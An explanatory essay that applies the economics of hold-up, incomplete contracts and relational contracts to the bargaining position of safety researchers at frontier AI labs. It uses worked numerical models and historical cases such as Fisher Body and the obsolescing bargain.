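# Why safety researchers lose bargaining power once their contributions are sunk

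## What safety researchers trade for influence, and why the trade cannot be fully written down

In the economics of contracts, the hold-up problem arises when one party has to spend money or effort before the other has to deliver its side of the deal. Once the first party has done so, the second can press for better terms, because the first can no longer walk away without a loss. Economists developed the idea for printing presses, mines and pipelines. It may also describe what happens to some employees of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety staff at these labs work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards or safety policy. Some of them took the job partly because they expected to have influence later.

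Suppose a landlord promises a tenant, over a handshake, not to raise the rent for five years if she pays for a new kitchen. She spends £8,000. A month later he asks for another £150 a month. The kitchen will not fit another flat, so she will probably pay if the increase costs her less than moving would. This is hold-up, which means using a partner's completed investment to get better terms than the two first agreed. Her kitchen is a sunk contribution because she cannot take it back. It is also a relationship-specific investment because it is worth more with this landlord than with any other. Her outside option is whatever she would get by leaving. Leverage is the ability to get concessions because the other side would lose by refusing them. The tenant had some leverage while the landlord still wanted a kitchen, but he has most of it now that she has paid for one.

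Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, gave a numerical example of the same situation. A press owner installs a machine for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers the costs. The best offer from anyone else at that site is $3,500. The publisher can therefore push the price down to just above $3,500 without losing the press, taking almost $2,000 a day from the owner. The economists stressed that the press owner can also exploit the publisher, because a newspaper that cannot print tomorrow loses heavily. They called Oliver Williamson's earlier work on the subject pathbreaking and credited the phrase "hold up" to Victor Goldberg, who had used it in writing about government regulation.

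A better contract often fails to solve this problem. Hart (2017) explains why in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the printed version of his Nobel lecture, using the example of a power plant that sets up next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract for coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter. The contract permits high-ash coal, and the mine's owner can charge a great deal for switching. An incomplete contract like this one leaves some future situations unsettled, or settles them in terms no court can check. The right to decide whatever the contract leaves open is called the residual control right, and it normally goes with ownership. An AI company owns its models, code and compute (the processing capacity for training, testing and running models), so its managers fill the gaps in a researcher's contract.

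### What changes hands

Safety staff supply more than research papers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare several, came out of alignment research and became a standard part of building commercial chatbots. Staff also build the evaluations a lab relies on before a launch, and they know how its systems fail. They contribute to the lab's reputation too. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Ellen means this as a criticism of the labs, but these benefits are also part of what staff have to trade.

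These contributions are not equally sunk, and the differences matter for how much leverage survives delivery.

| What safety staff supply | What the lab keeps if they leave | What goes with them |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | The method, the code and the models that came out of it | The next method |
| Evaluations | Existing tests and their results | The judgement to design tests for new capabilities |
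| Knowledge of the lab's systems | Whatever they wrote down | The rest, much of which has little use elsewhere |
| Public credibility | Goodwill already won with officials and customers | Future endorsement, and some of the old goodwill if they resign loudly |
| Help in recruiting | Colleagues who have already joined | People who would have followed later |

In return, besides pay, safety staff tend to want compute for their own experiments, the power to veto or at least delay releases, freedom to publish, and access for outside evaluators whom the lab's managers cannot instruct. Each competes with something else the lab could do. For example, a product team cannot use compute that goes to a safety experiment. Managers might also want to keep safety findings to themselves, even though publishing seems to take fewer resources. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives several possible reasons: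 an advantage over rivals if the law tightens, the reputation of being the only safe lab, or a wish to avoid bad press.

The timing is awkward for the staff because they contribute much of what they have to offer early, such as a method or a name on the website, but most of what they want in return isn't due until a model is finished and a delay has become expensive.

### Why the bargain stays incomplete

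Even managers who sincerely wanted to bind their lab to "adequate safety effort" would struggle to write the contract. *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, uses a researcher's contract as its example of one that nobody can write properly. Research is uncertain, so the parties may be unable to specify the invention beforehand, and a court may be unable to verify its quality or its effect on the employer's profit afterwards. Contracts with safety staff are harder still to write because the employer's side of the deal is also open-ended. A promise of enough testing doesn't settle which capabilities to test for, and some of them may not exist when the contract is signed. A fixed share of compute is more specific, but the parties would still have to define the total, the years it covers, and whether routine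 work on product safeguards counts towards the share.

The drafting problem also appears in *What if AI safety employees unionised*, an online essay about staff who agree to resign together if their employer crosses certain red lines. Crossing a line has to be serious enough that staff would give up their unvested shares over it, but happen early enough that resigning still helps. An employer who dislikes the agreement will also look for ways to carry on without technically crossing a line.

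Enforcement is a separate problem. Most American employment is at will, so either side may end it at any time for any lawful reason, and such a job gives the employee no claim on the company's priorities. Ellen writes that managers can assign research an employee never signed up for, and the employee can comply or lose the job. Collective bargaining may not cover research priorities either. According to the essay on unions, American labour law obliges employers to bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", which probably leaves out business strategy. The law also excludes supervisors, a category that may cover anyone who leads a team. Matt Bruenig, who writes on labour law, disagreed with much of this reading, and the essay includes a note conceding that a union now looks more feasible.

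Ownership settles most of what a contract leaves open. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences compares a researcher on a fixed salary with one who owns the invention. The owner can withhold it or sell it at a price that reflects its quality. The salaried researcher has no bargaining power once the work exists, because the employer already owns it and can use it freely. This case is stylised, since a real employee can still withhold the next idea, but it fits a safety researcher's position after delivery fairly well. Promises about what happens after delivery have to rest on something other than ownership. One possibility is a relational contract, a promise that people keep because breaking it would lose them valuable future cooperation. Another is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes breaking the promise either impossible or harmful to whoever breaks it.

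### Three processes that look alike

People who complain that a lab "got what it wanted" from its safety team may be describing any of three things.

Hold-up in the strict sense needs a specific investment. A researcher who has spent two years learning the internals of one company's models has knowledge that loses much of its value if she leaves, so managers can push her terms down towards what she would get elsewhere. The lab is exposed too. Klein and colleagues criticised an earlier theory of job training for overlooking that an employee can also threaten to quit after the firm has paid to train her. In their starkest example, a farmer has spent $300,000 on a peach crop that will sell for $400,000, and at harvest time the pickers, who can keep other pickers out, demand $390,000. An evaluation team whose results a lab must have before a launch is in roughly the same position as the pickers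 for a week or two.

A researcher who delivers work now in exchange for a promise of influence later takes a different risk, similar to lending without security. This risk doesn't depend on how specific her skills are to one lab. Suppose her skills are worth exactly as much at four other labs. She has an excellent outside option, and nobody can push her pay below it. But if she handed over a training method last year in exchange for a say over next year's release, she can't take the method back if the lab doesn't give her that say. She can use her outside option to negotiate a new deal, but not to enforce the old one.

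Staff can lose bargaining power by becoming easier to replace, even if nobody breaks a promise. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models a firm and its workers over two periods. In the first, the firm records how workers do their jobs and trains an AI system on the records, so that in the second, even a vacant position produces something. That improves the firm's outside option and lowers the wage a worker can bargain for. The result depends on two assumptions that hold at least roughly in a research lab: a contract cannot specify how much know-how a person reveals, and a contract signed now does not fix later terms. One worker's records also weaken the other workers' positions, because the firm needs only a limited number of examples of the same skill.

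Workers do seem more reluctant to share records of their work once they learn that the records could train AI. In a later version of the study, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 971 people on a survey platform watched one of two videos. Of those who learned that records of their work could train AI, 41 per cent turned down $10 for their past survey data, against 25 per cent of the others. Selling survey data for $10 is very different from an alignment researcher bargaining for a release veto, so the finding is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of its size. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the same transfer the "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who check and correct AI output turn their own experience into software that somebody else owns. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) adds that a company's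 AI tools can keep using this know-how after the person has left.

In Hart's coal mine example, buying the mine protects the power plant only because the plant's owner can replace the mine's manager. An indispensable manager could demand a huge rise even as an employee. Similarly, a lab's ownership of its models takes leverage away from safety staff only to the extent that someone or something else can do their work.

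### Four rival explanations

A broken promise after a delivered contribution looks like hold-up, but it has other possible causes.

Safety staff may never have had any leverage to lose. *It will cost you nothing to bribe a utilitarian*, a self-described joke article about a real dynamic, argues this with a small model. Suppose a lab needs *k* safety-minded hires to look responsible, and looking responsible is worth *U* to it. Each candidate *i* cares about some amount of extra safety spending, *s<sub>i</sub>*, and should demand that much before joining. The lab should then make the hires only if the *k* smallest demands add up to no more than *U*. But each candidate takes the lab's general course as given, compares joining with staying away, and reasons that a small amount of extra safety spending, ε, is better than none. The lab can therefore get all *k* hires for a total of *k*ε, which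 can be as small as it likes.

A commenter objected that several labs would have to bid against one another. That competition helps candidates while they are scarce, but if willing recruits keep arriving, what labs must offer falls however many are hiring. In the model too, if exactly *k* candidates existed, any one of them could deprive the lab of all of *U* by refusing, and would be in a strong position. The argument therefore depends on a surplus of people who think, as one of Ellen's critics does, that if a safety-minded person turns the job down, someone less qualified and less careful will take it.

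Whether such a surplus exists is disputed. *AI safety has 12 months left* attributes staff leverage to scarcity and expects automation to erode it. One reader replied that safety researchers may never have had any leverage, if labs fund their work mainly to keep star capability researchers (those who make models more powerful) happy. Another called the no-leverage view "really, really false". Brookings' *Researchers United*, by a venture capitalist writing in early 2025, makes the most confident case that staff do have leverage. It cites a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world could build a leading model, and pay packages of $5 million or more, though it grants that executives control the budgets and that others replace those who resign. These figures describe model builders, so safety staff benefit from that scarcity only to the extent that the builders would also leave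 over safety. Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, reports that Google DeepMind's employees in Britain voted to unionise for reasons other than higher pay, which suggests that at least some of them think they have something to bargain with. In any particular case, one can check whether the lab ever made a substantial concession to get its safety staff. If every concession was minor from the start, there was little for hold-up to take away.

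Competition could also explain why a lab breaks a promise to its safety team. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes commercial pressure that risks a race to the bottom on safety. A manager who cuts a safety team's compute because a rival has just released a better model might have done the same to a team that had delivered nothing yet. Checking whether the cut followed the team's delivery or the rival's launch helps separate the two explanations. They will often overlap, though, because competition can give the manager a reason to break a promise while the sunk contribution removes the penalty.

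Managers may also have honestly changed their minds. Klein and colleagues concede that outsiders have difficulty telling opportunism from a good-faith change to a contract. The opportunistic publisher in their example can plausibly say that the newspaper business is depressed. AI risk makes the problem much harder because informed people disagree about how large the risk is. A manager and a researcher can sincerely disagree about whether a model is safe enough to ship. Evidence from before the dispute is more useful than anything either of them says during it.

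Last, the record is skewed toward broken promises. Staff who got what they were promised mostly stay and have little reason to write about it, while those who resign over a broken promise sometimes explain why in public. The rest of the record is secondhand. For example, Ellen passes on a report, which came through intermediaries and which Ellen could not confirm, that Google managers were moving DeepMind safety researchers' hours to product work on Gemini. The bias can also run the other way, since people with unvested shares have reasons to keep quiet.

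### How far the theory has been applied

Nobody appears to have published an application of hold-up theory, by name, to the safety staff of AI labs. James Malcomson surveyed hold-up in ordinary employment in *Contracts, Hold-Up, and Labor Markets* (1997). He concluded that contracts that lead both firm and employee to make efficient specific investments are problematic, so one side should make them all where possible. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the theory to the relation between people and AI systems. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents* (2026) has AI agents play a hold-up game against each other. People arguing online about researchers' leverage use the vocabulary of bargaining but not contract theory. Treating safety staff as the investing party is an extension of this work that could fail.

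The comparison with the standard hold-up model is most likely to fail on motive. The parties in the textbook model want a larger share of the money. A safety researcher may want the lab's models to be safe, in which case she gains if the lab uses her method well, even if it breaks every promise it made to her. She might therefore hand over her work even if she expects the lab to break those promises. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that economists can adapt the framework to unselfish people, but the standard prediction of underinvestment may then weaken. In Hart's example of underinvestment, a power plant owner who fears hold-up by a mine would build midway between several mines and pay more for transport. Similarly, a safety researcher who feared hold-up would pick problems whose solutions any lab could use, or work for an outside evaluator at lower pay.

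## A worked model of leverage before and after delivery

How much leverage a team loses on delivery depends on what each side could do without a deal, before and after delivery. Suppose a safety team at a frontier lab can develop a training method worth 100 to the lab. The lab gets 80 of that when the team hands over the method and 20 from later upkeep, such as repairing the method when it fails on a new model. The units could be millions of dollars, though the team might take its share as compute or a say over releases.

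Before the handover, the team could take the method to another employer for 40. The lab would have nothing without the method, so its outside option is 0. A deal therefore creates 100 − 40 − 0 = 60 more than the two would have separately, which economists call the surplus. Under a rule John Nash proposed in 1950, the two sides pick the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal (*Bargaining Solutions*, lecture notes, 2026). If the team gets *x*, that product is (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 70. When the bargainers are equally strong and can divide the value freely, the rule always gives each side its outside option plus half the surplus, which here is 40 + 30 = 70 for the team and 0 + 30 = 30 for the lab.

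Now suppose the lab promises the team its 70 but doesn't have to provide it until after delivery. Once the lab has the method, it holds 80 whatever happens. The team has only its upkeep skills left to sell, and the best offer for those elsewhere is 10. The surplus has shrunk to 100 − 80 − 10 = 10. If the lab reopens the bargain, the team gets 10 + 5 = 15 and the lab gets 80 + 5 = 85. The lab gains the 55 that the team loses.

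Nobody leaves in this example, before or after delivery. Miklánek makes the general point in his lecture slides, *Game Theory*, that outside options determine the outcome even though neither side uses them. A safety team that keeps working at a lab may therefore have lost most of what the lab promised, so a lack of resignations is weak evidence that the lab kept its word.

Miklánek also lists reasons the split might be unequal, including differences in bargaining power. A team that captured the whole surplus would get 100 before delivery and 20 afterwards. A team that captured none of it would get 40 before and 10 afterwards. So even a team that captured all of the surplus after delivery would get less than one that captured none of it before. Some other bargaining models treat an outside option as a floor under an equal split rather than as its starting point. On that view the team's share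 would still fall, from 50 to 10.

### Why the team may refuse to do the work

Suppose developing the method takes the team 25 in effort, wherever it does the work. If the team believes the promise, it expects 70 − 25 = 45 from working inside the lab. If it foresees that it will end up with 15, it expects 15 − 25 = −10 inside the lab and 40 − 25 = 15 elsewhere, so it will not do the work inside the lab.

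The lab also loses, getting nothing instead of the 30 it would have kept if the team had trusted it. Together, the two sides end up with 15 instead of 75. The lab would therefore want to bind itself before the work began if it could, which is the purpose of commitment devices.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) reach a starker result in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*. In the simplest version of their model, the worker foresees that the employer will take the output without paying, and so does no costly work. The economists admit that this may seem trivial and unrealistic, because this version leaves out formal contracts. A safety researcher has a salary, which buys a good deal of work. The prediction is therefore about effort that no contract covers, such as spending a weekend on a problem nobody assigned, or telling colleagues about a trick that would be easy to keep quiet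 about.

Bargaining before delivery has its own drawback, because every extra 10 on the team's outside option raises its share by 5, even if whatever raised the option does nothing for the lab. Baker and colleagues show that a worker who owns the output may put effort into making it valuable to others purely to get a better price. Besides fear of hold-up, this gives a safety team another reason to prefer methods that any lab could use. Managers who complain that researchers care too much about their reputation outside the company may sometimes be describing this behavior.

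### When the lab keeps its word anyway

Most labs want more than one method from their safety staff, and this gives them a reason to keep promises that no court would enforce. Suppose that if the lab breaks its promise, no safety team will ever again work for it on trust. It gains 55 once and loses its 30 on every later project. How much that future loss weighs depends on the lab's discount factor, δ, which is what a gain of 1 on the next project is worth to it now. A lab with a δ of 0.9 treats 100 on the next project as worth 90 today. It keeps its word if the one-off gain is no larger than the value of everything it would lose later:

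55 ≤ 30(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 30δ / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 55/85, or about 0.65. If later cooperation is worth only 10 per project, the threshold is 55/65, or about 0.85. In general, if a lab would gain *G* by breaking a promise and lose *L* on each later project, it keeps the promise only if δ is at least *G* / (*G* + *L*).

This is a simple relational contract. Baker and colleagues point out that such a contract, unlike a formal one, can depend on things both sides can see but a court could not check, such as whether a piece of safety research was any good. In their model, an employer who owns the output honours a promised bonus if the bonus is no larger than the future gains from cooperation, discounted at an interest rate *r*. Since δ is 1/(1 + *r*), their condition is the same as the one above. With 30 at stake on each later project, the lab keeps its word at any interest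 rate up to about 55 per cent per project, but with 10 at stake the limit falls to 18 per cent. If a project takes two years, the lower limit is a little under 9 per cent a year, and investors in a young technology company often expect a higher return than that.

δ depends on the chance that there will be a next project as well as on the lab's patience, because, as Baker and colleagues note, one can read an endless relationship as one that ends at a random date. Take a patient lab whose δ would be 0.9 if the next project were certain. When 30 is at stake each time, the lab keeps its promise only if it thinks there is at least a 72 per cent chance of working with safety staff on such terms again. When 10 is at stake, it needs to be 94 per cent sure. If both sides know which project will be the last, the lab has no reason to keep its promise on that one. The team on the project before it can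 work this out, and so can every earlier team, so the arrangement may unravel.

Later cooperation might be worth only 10 because other researchers would take the same jobs on worse terms, or because the lab expects AI to do much of the research. A protest by the current team matters much less than the threat that future researchers will hear about the broken promise and stay away. If the current team refuses to do the upkeep, the lab has 80 instead of 85, and the threshold falls only from 0.65 to 0.63.

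The amount a lab can credibly promise is also limited. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that the value of future cooperation caps how far pay can depend on promises the parties must enforce themselves. A very generous promise to a safety team may therefore be less believable than a modest one, because a larger promise is more tempting to break but doesn't make the relationship more valuable.

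A promise that was credible when the lab made it can also stop being credible. Benjamin Klein, lead author of the 1978 article that introduced the printing press example, explains how in *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009). He argues that a hold-up needs no deceit. It happens when an event that the contract doesn't cover pushes the relationship outside its "self-enforcing range", the range of circumstances in which reputation is enough to keep both sides honest. A lab with a δ of 0.7 and 30 at stake on each later project will resist any temptation up to 70, including the original 55. Suppose a rival then releases a better model, and keeping the promise would mean delaying a launch and losing another 20. The temptation rises to 75, and the lab breaks its word, though its managers may have been sincere when they gave it. The rival's release accounts for only 20 of the 75, and the other 55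 was there because the team had already delivered.

### When leverage survives delivery

The fall from 70 to 15 depends on the assumed numbers, and in some realistic cases the team does much better. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Lab's fallback | Team's fallback | Team gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | 0 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| After delivery, original example | 80 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
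| After delivery, with 70 of the value in upkeep | 30 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| After delivery, when a public walkout would cost the lab 40 | 40 | 10 | 35 | 65 |
| After delivery, when a rival offers the team 40 | 80 | 40 | 40, by leaving | 80 |

The third row covers know-how that stays in people's heads. If only the team understands why the method works, the lab gets 30 on delivery and has to keep the team to get the other 70. The lab can't simply buy that know-how, because nobody can sign away the ability to quit. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991), a working paper that became a journal article in 1994, builds a theory of lending on this fact. In one of its examples, an entrepreneur's project earns 10 in each period and is worth nothing without him. He can commit to work for one period and keep only 2, because if he refuses to pay at the end,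 the investor can seize the whole 10. But he can't commit to the same terms for two periods, because at the start of the second he can threaten to quit and raise his share from 2 to 5. His know-how gives him the upper hand over the investor, who has already put in money. Three researchers would have the same advantage over a lab that had built its next model around a method only they could repair.

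A public walkout has a similar effect. If it would make customers and officials trust the lab less, the lab can no longer count on getting 80 without the team. But the threat helps only if the lab believes the team would carry it out, and team members may lose money and future jobs by resigning publicly.

Rival bids for a researcher's general skills help in a different way, protecting her income much better than her influence over the lab she leaves. If another lab offers the team 40 for its next project, the present lab can't profitably match the offer, because upkeep is worth only 20 to it. The team leaves with 40, far better than 15. It still doesn't get its 70, and if part of that 70 was a say over how the lab uses the method, it has lost that say completely.

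Delivering the work in instalments can help even if nothing else changes. If the method is split into four parts, each worth a quarter of the whole, and a quarter of the promised 70 is due after each, the lab's gain from breaking its word falls to about 14 and its loss on each later instalment to 7.5. The threshold is still 0.65, but the lab waits only a quarter as long for the next instalment as it would for the next full project. A lab with a δ of 0.6 per project would break a promise about the whole method, but its δ per instalment is the fourth root of 0.6, or 0.88, which is well above the threshold. This only works if a quarter of a method is of some use on its own and more instalments will follow. Evaluations probably meet these conditions better than a single breakthrough, since each new model needs testing.

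### The obsolescing bargain

The closest earlier statement of this pattern concerns mines and oil wells. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" between multinational companies and the governments of the countries where they invest. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises Vernon's argument that the company starts with the advantage because it could invest elsewhere and has skills the country lacks. The government therefore offers good terms to attract it. Once the company has sunk its money into the country, its assets become hostages, and the government can raise taxes, add conditions or take the assets.

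Vernon describes two other ways a foreign company can lose leverage besides sinking its investment. The longer it stays, the less the government may think it is getting in return, especially if the project is more profitable than expected and the profits go abroad. Local firms also learn the business and could replace the company. Both could happen to a safety team. Managers may come to see an old method as simply part of how their company trains models, and other employees may learn to maintain it.

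The theory seemed to explain why so many governments nationalised foreign mines and oil companies in the early 1970s, but it has done less well since. Eden and colleagues report that many case studies found companies keeping their bargaining power, and that most scholars of international business had come to think the model was no longer useful. Eden and colleagues wanted to keep the framework but drop the assumption that bargains usually obsolesce.

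The exceptions match the cases in which a safety team would keep its leverage. Manufacturers, especially in high technology, did better than mines because their investments were smaller and easier to move, their knowledge was harder to copy, and governments still wanted the next technology from them. One study of foreign firms in India between 1973 and 1985 found that those with more advanced technology were better at keeping their terms from getting worse. In Mexico, the government's power over foreign carmakers was greatest when they wanted to enter the market, and the companies grew stronger once local suppliers and dealers depended on them. When Canada brought in its National Energy Program, oil companies defeated it by moving their rigs out of the country, cancelling new investment and getting the American government to intervene for them.

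Allies mattered even for companies that couldn't move. Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, got almost full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. Two companies are a very small sample, but they are unusually comparable because both had sunk their money into the same industry in the same country. A safety team's allies might be customers, regulators or outside researchers who would notice if the lab dropped its commitments.

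### Fisher Body

People, unlike a physical asset such as a mine, can threaten to resign. The best-known example in the economics of hold-up involves specialists who are said to have exploited a much larger company. In 1919 General Motors (GM) bought 60 per cent of Fisher Body, a car-body maker run by six brothers, and agreed to buy its closed (roofed) bodies for ten years at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. In the account that Klein and his co-authors made famous, the brothers took advantage of the formula by using too much labour and refusing to build near GM's factories. GM ended the hold-up by buying the rest of the company in 1926.

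Much of this seems to be wrong. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, found that all the body plants Fisher Body built between 1922 and 1925 were near GM plants, and concluded that there was no evidence of any hold-up. Klein later accepted that the new plants of 1922 to 1924 were next to GM's, but argued that the Fisher brothers had used their reluctance to build there as a threat. In his account, GM paid for half of the new investment while the pricing formula stayed the same, so the brothers made more on less of their own capital. Coase had offered a more innocent explanation, that customers normally pay for equipment that serves only them. Wright (2007), in the blog post *Klein v. Coase III*, says that people still disagreed about the facts after thousands of pages of debate and a whole issue of a journal.

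The evidence for a later hold-up is much better. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, agrees with Coase that the brothers did not hold up GM before 1926, but finds that they did so in 1934, when they were its employees. They had lost a fortune in the Depression and wanted GM shares, which they expected to rise. They asked for an option on 200,000 shares at $40 and, when GM refused, announced that they would all leave. They settled for 100,000. Lawyers advised that the company couldn't legally grant the option, so top executives at GM and at the chemical company DuPont, a major GM shareholder, offered shares of their own. The chapter *The holdup game* (2020) quotes William du Pont, who at the time called the threat "almost a hold up". Letters from people on the other side of the bargain describe this threat, whereas in the dispute over the 1920s a threat has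 to be inferred from a financing arrangement.

Owning the factories hadn't protected GM because it didn't know how to run them. The brothers had deliberately kept their division apart, and eight years after the purchase GM's other managers still knew little about making car bodies. Most large independent suppliers had disappeared, so GM had almost nowhere else to buy them. It also feared that the brothers would join a competitor and take staff with them. In the worked example's terms, GM had a poor fallback and the brothers had a good one, even though they had sold their company long before.

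Klein argued that specialised knowledge usually belongs to a whole team, and that a threat by all its members to leave together is generally not credible. The Fishers were an exception because they were brothers. When GM tried to recruit only the four younger ones in 1918, Lawrence Fisher replied that nobody could split them up. A safety team of fifty researchers with different mortgages, visas and views about AI would find it much harder to act together.

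GM also acted to prevent a repeat. It released the options in three yearly instalments to give the brothers a reason to stay, forced the two eldest to retire, and took over management of the division with help from the other four. Safety staff who use their leverage openly might expect something similar, since a lab that has just discovered how much it depends on six people has good reason to make them write everything down.

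### What the model leaves out

The worked example treats the team's reward as money, although many safety researchers also care about what happens to the method. A team that expects to end up with 15 would do 25 worse inside the lab than elsewhere, but it might still do the work there if making this lab's models safer was worth at least 25 to it. Caring about the method also weakens the team's bargaining position over upkeep. If the team would mind the method falling into disrepair as much as losing 6, its threat to stop work is less convincing, and it gets 12 instead of 15 under the same bargaining rule.

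The example also leaves out loyalty. Freeland found that Alfred Sloan, GM's president, had deliberately let the Fisher brothers keep their independence, hoping they would come to identify with the company. Even during the hold-up, Sloan objected when DuPont's side wanted to make the options conditional on a guarantee that the brothers would stay. Freeland thinks the approach worked until the brothers lost their money. A safety team's trust in its managers may similarly make both sides behave better than the example predicts, at least until one side comes under serious financial pressure.

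The model's largest omission is probably disagreement about risk, which can make a lab quick to offer promises that it will later find hard to keep. For example, a lab might offer its safety team a veto over releases. Using the veto would cost the lab 200, but managers think there is only a 5 per cent chance that the team will ever want to, so the offer seems to cost them 10. The researchers put the chance at 50 per cent and accept lower pay in return. If the team does want to use the veto, the lab could save 200 by overriding it. With 30 at stake on each later project, the lab will honour the veto only if its discount factor is at least 0.87.

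## Commitment devices in theory and in laboratory experiments

In the worked example, the team's share falls from 70 to 15 because delivery raises the lab's fallback and lowers the team's. A lab that wants its safety staff to trust it can try to prevent one of those changes or hand the decision to someone with less to gain from breaking the promise. Economists have studied both approaches for decades, mostly with factories and suppliers in mind.

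### Ownership and access

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), used the hold-up problem to develop a theory of who should own an asset. Owners hold the residual control rights and keep the asset if the partnership ends, so ownership improves a party's fallback and makes it safer for that party to invest. Roughly, the theory implies that the side whose investment matters more should own the asset.

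A safety team would have much more bargaining power if it owned its training method and only licensed it to the lab. Even after delivery, the lab would have nothing without a licence, and the team could still take the method elsewhere for 40. If the lab renegotiated, the team would get 70 again.

But the lab may have to invest as well. If it spends 35 rebuilding its training systems around the method, and the team can then renegotiate, the lab gets 30 and loses 5. It will refuse to start, even though the project would leave the two sides with 40 after all costs, compared with 15 if the team worked elsewhere. Team ownership then exposes the lab to hold-up instead of the team. For the AI models themselves, the theory probably favours ownership by the lab, since many people besides the safety team have built their work around them. The case for team ownership is stronger for something separable,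 such as a set of tests. Researchers who leave to found an independent evaluator, and sell the same tests to several labs, have in effect chosen this device. It works less well for ideas, because an engineer who has read the code can often write something similar.

Guaranteed access to a critical resource is a weaker commitment device. Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2017), in a short survey of proposed solutions, cite work by Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales showing that controlling who can use such a resource sometimes works better than the alternatives. A safety team with guaranteed access to unreleased models can become the only group that understands them, which makes it hard to replace. However, whoever runs the system can quickly withdraw that access.

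### Stages, deposits and publication

Delivery in instalments reduces the lab's temptation to break its word, as the worked model showed. Card, Devicienti and Maida (2013), in *Rent-sharing, Holdup, and Wages*, give another reason to proceed in stages, which is that an investor who can still stop halfway has something to bargain with. In their model a firm buys machinery, and its workers can demand higher pay once the machinery is in place. Call the workers' share of the surplus β, and let *h* be the fraction of the money that the firm could not recover even by halting the project midway. If capital normally costs *r*, the firm invests as though it cost

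*r* × [1 + *h*β / (1 − β)]

When the two sides have equal bargaining power, β is ½ and the apparent cost is *r*(1 + *h*). A firm that can recover nothing treats machinery as twice as expensive as it is, and buys too little. If it could recover three-quarters by stopping, the mark-up would be only 25 per cent.

A safety team could likewise hold back the next round of evaluations until it receives this quarter's compute. Staging fails when the lab can work out the last part of a method from the earlier parts. It also fails when the lab's most important promise, such as giving the team a say over the release, comes due at the end, when the team may have nothing left to hold back.

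Payment in advance avoids the problem if the payment is money. In the 2010 version of their study, Card and colleagues suggested that workers' wages are lower at first because the workers will later capture some of the return on sunk capital. A safety team that expects to lose 55 after delivery could similarly ask for 55 more in salary at the start. However, if the payment is a say in a future decision, the lab can't deliver it in advance.

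A lab could instead put something valuable in escrow, with a third party who releases it on agreed conditions. The deposit can be smaller than the lab's gain from breaking its promise, because the lab would also lose future cooperation. For example, a lab with a discount factor of 0.7 might expect to gain 10 from each later project with safety staff who trust it. That future cooperation is worth about 23 to the lab, less than the 55 it would gain by breaking its promise. A deposit of 32, forfeited if the lab breaks its promise, makes up the difference.

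Escrow still requires someone to decide whether the lab broke its promise, so it suits promises that are easy to check, such as providing a number of processor-hours by a certain date. If the team collects the forfeited deposit, it has a reason to allege a breach. If the deposit goes to a charity instead, the lab and the team both have a reason to settle quietly rather than let the charity collect it.

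A right to publish strengthens the team's bargaining position because other employers can judge published work. Their best offer to the team after delivery might then be 20 instead of 10, and under the bargaining rule in the worked example, the team would get 20 instead of 15. That gain is small, but future recruits can also learn from publications how the lab treats its safety findings, so breaking a promise would hurt the lab more. The usual weak point is the lab's review of papers before publication, because a manager who can always ask for one more check has most of the power of one who can forbid publication.

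### Outside enforcement and cleverer contracts

American courts cannot check many of the promises a lab might make to its safety staff, and they are reluctant to look inside a company at all. Blair and Stout (1999) observe in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* that courts generally refuse to intervene in disputes over how a corporation uses its resources and divides the proceeds. A technical arbitrator could check more than a judge can, such as whether evaluators had enough time with a model before its release. But the arbitrator would still depend on the lab for most of the evidence, and someone with the right to bring a complaint would have to be willing to bring it.

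Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1999) made a more fundamental objection to the theory of incomplete contracts. They argued that the parties don't need to describe every future event in advance, as long as they can foresee what the possible outcomes would be worth to them. A suitably designed contract can make them reveal the facts later.

Suppose a method turns out to be worth either 100 or 40 to the lab, and both sides know which, but no court can tell. Such a contract might require the lab to state the value and pay the team 70 per cent of it. If the lab states 40, the team may challenge. The lab then pays a fine of 100 and receives an offer to use the method for 60. If the method is really worth 100, the lab will accept, which exposes the lie, and the team collects the fine. If it is really worth 40, the lab will decline, and the team must pay a fine for a false challenge. Both sides foresee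 this, so the lab tells the truth and the team never challenges. The court only has to check what each side said and accepted.

Defenders of the older theory, including Hart and Moore, replied that the parties can renegotiate. A lab that had lied could decline the method at 60, knowing that the team would rather sell for less than let the method go to waste. Declining would then no longer show that the lab had told the truth. In practice, few researchers could pay such a fine, and English and American courts often refuse to enforce penalties much larger than the harm.

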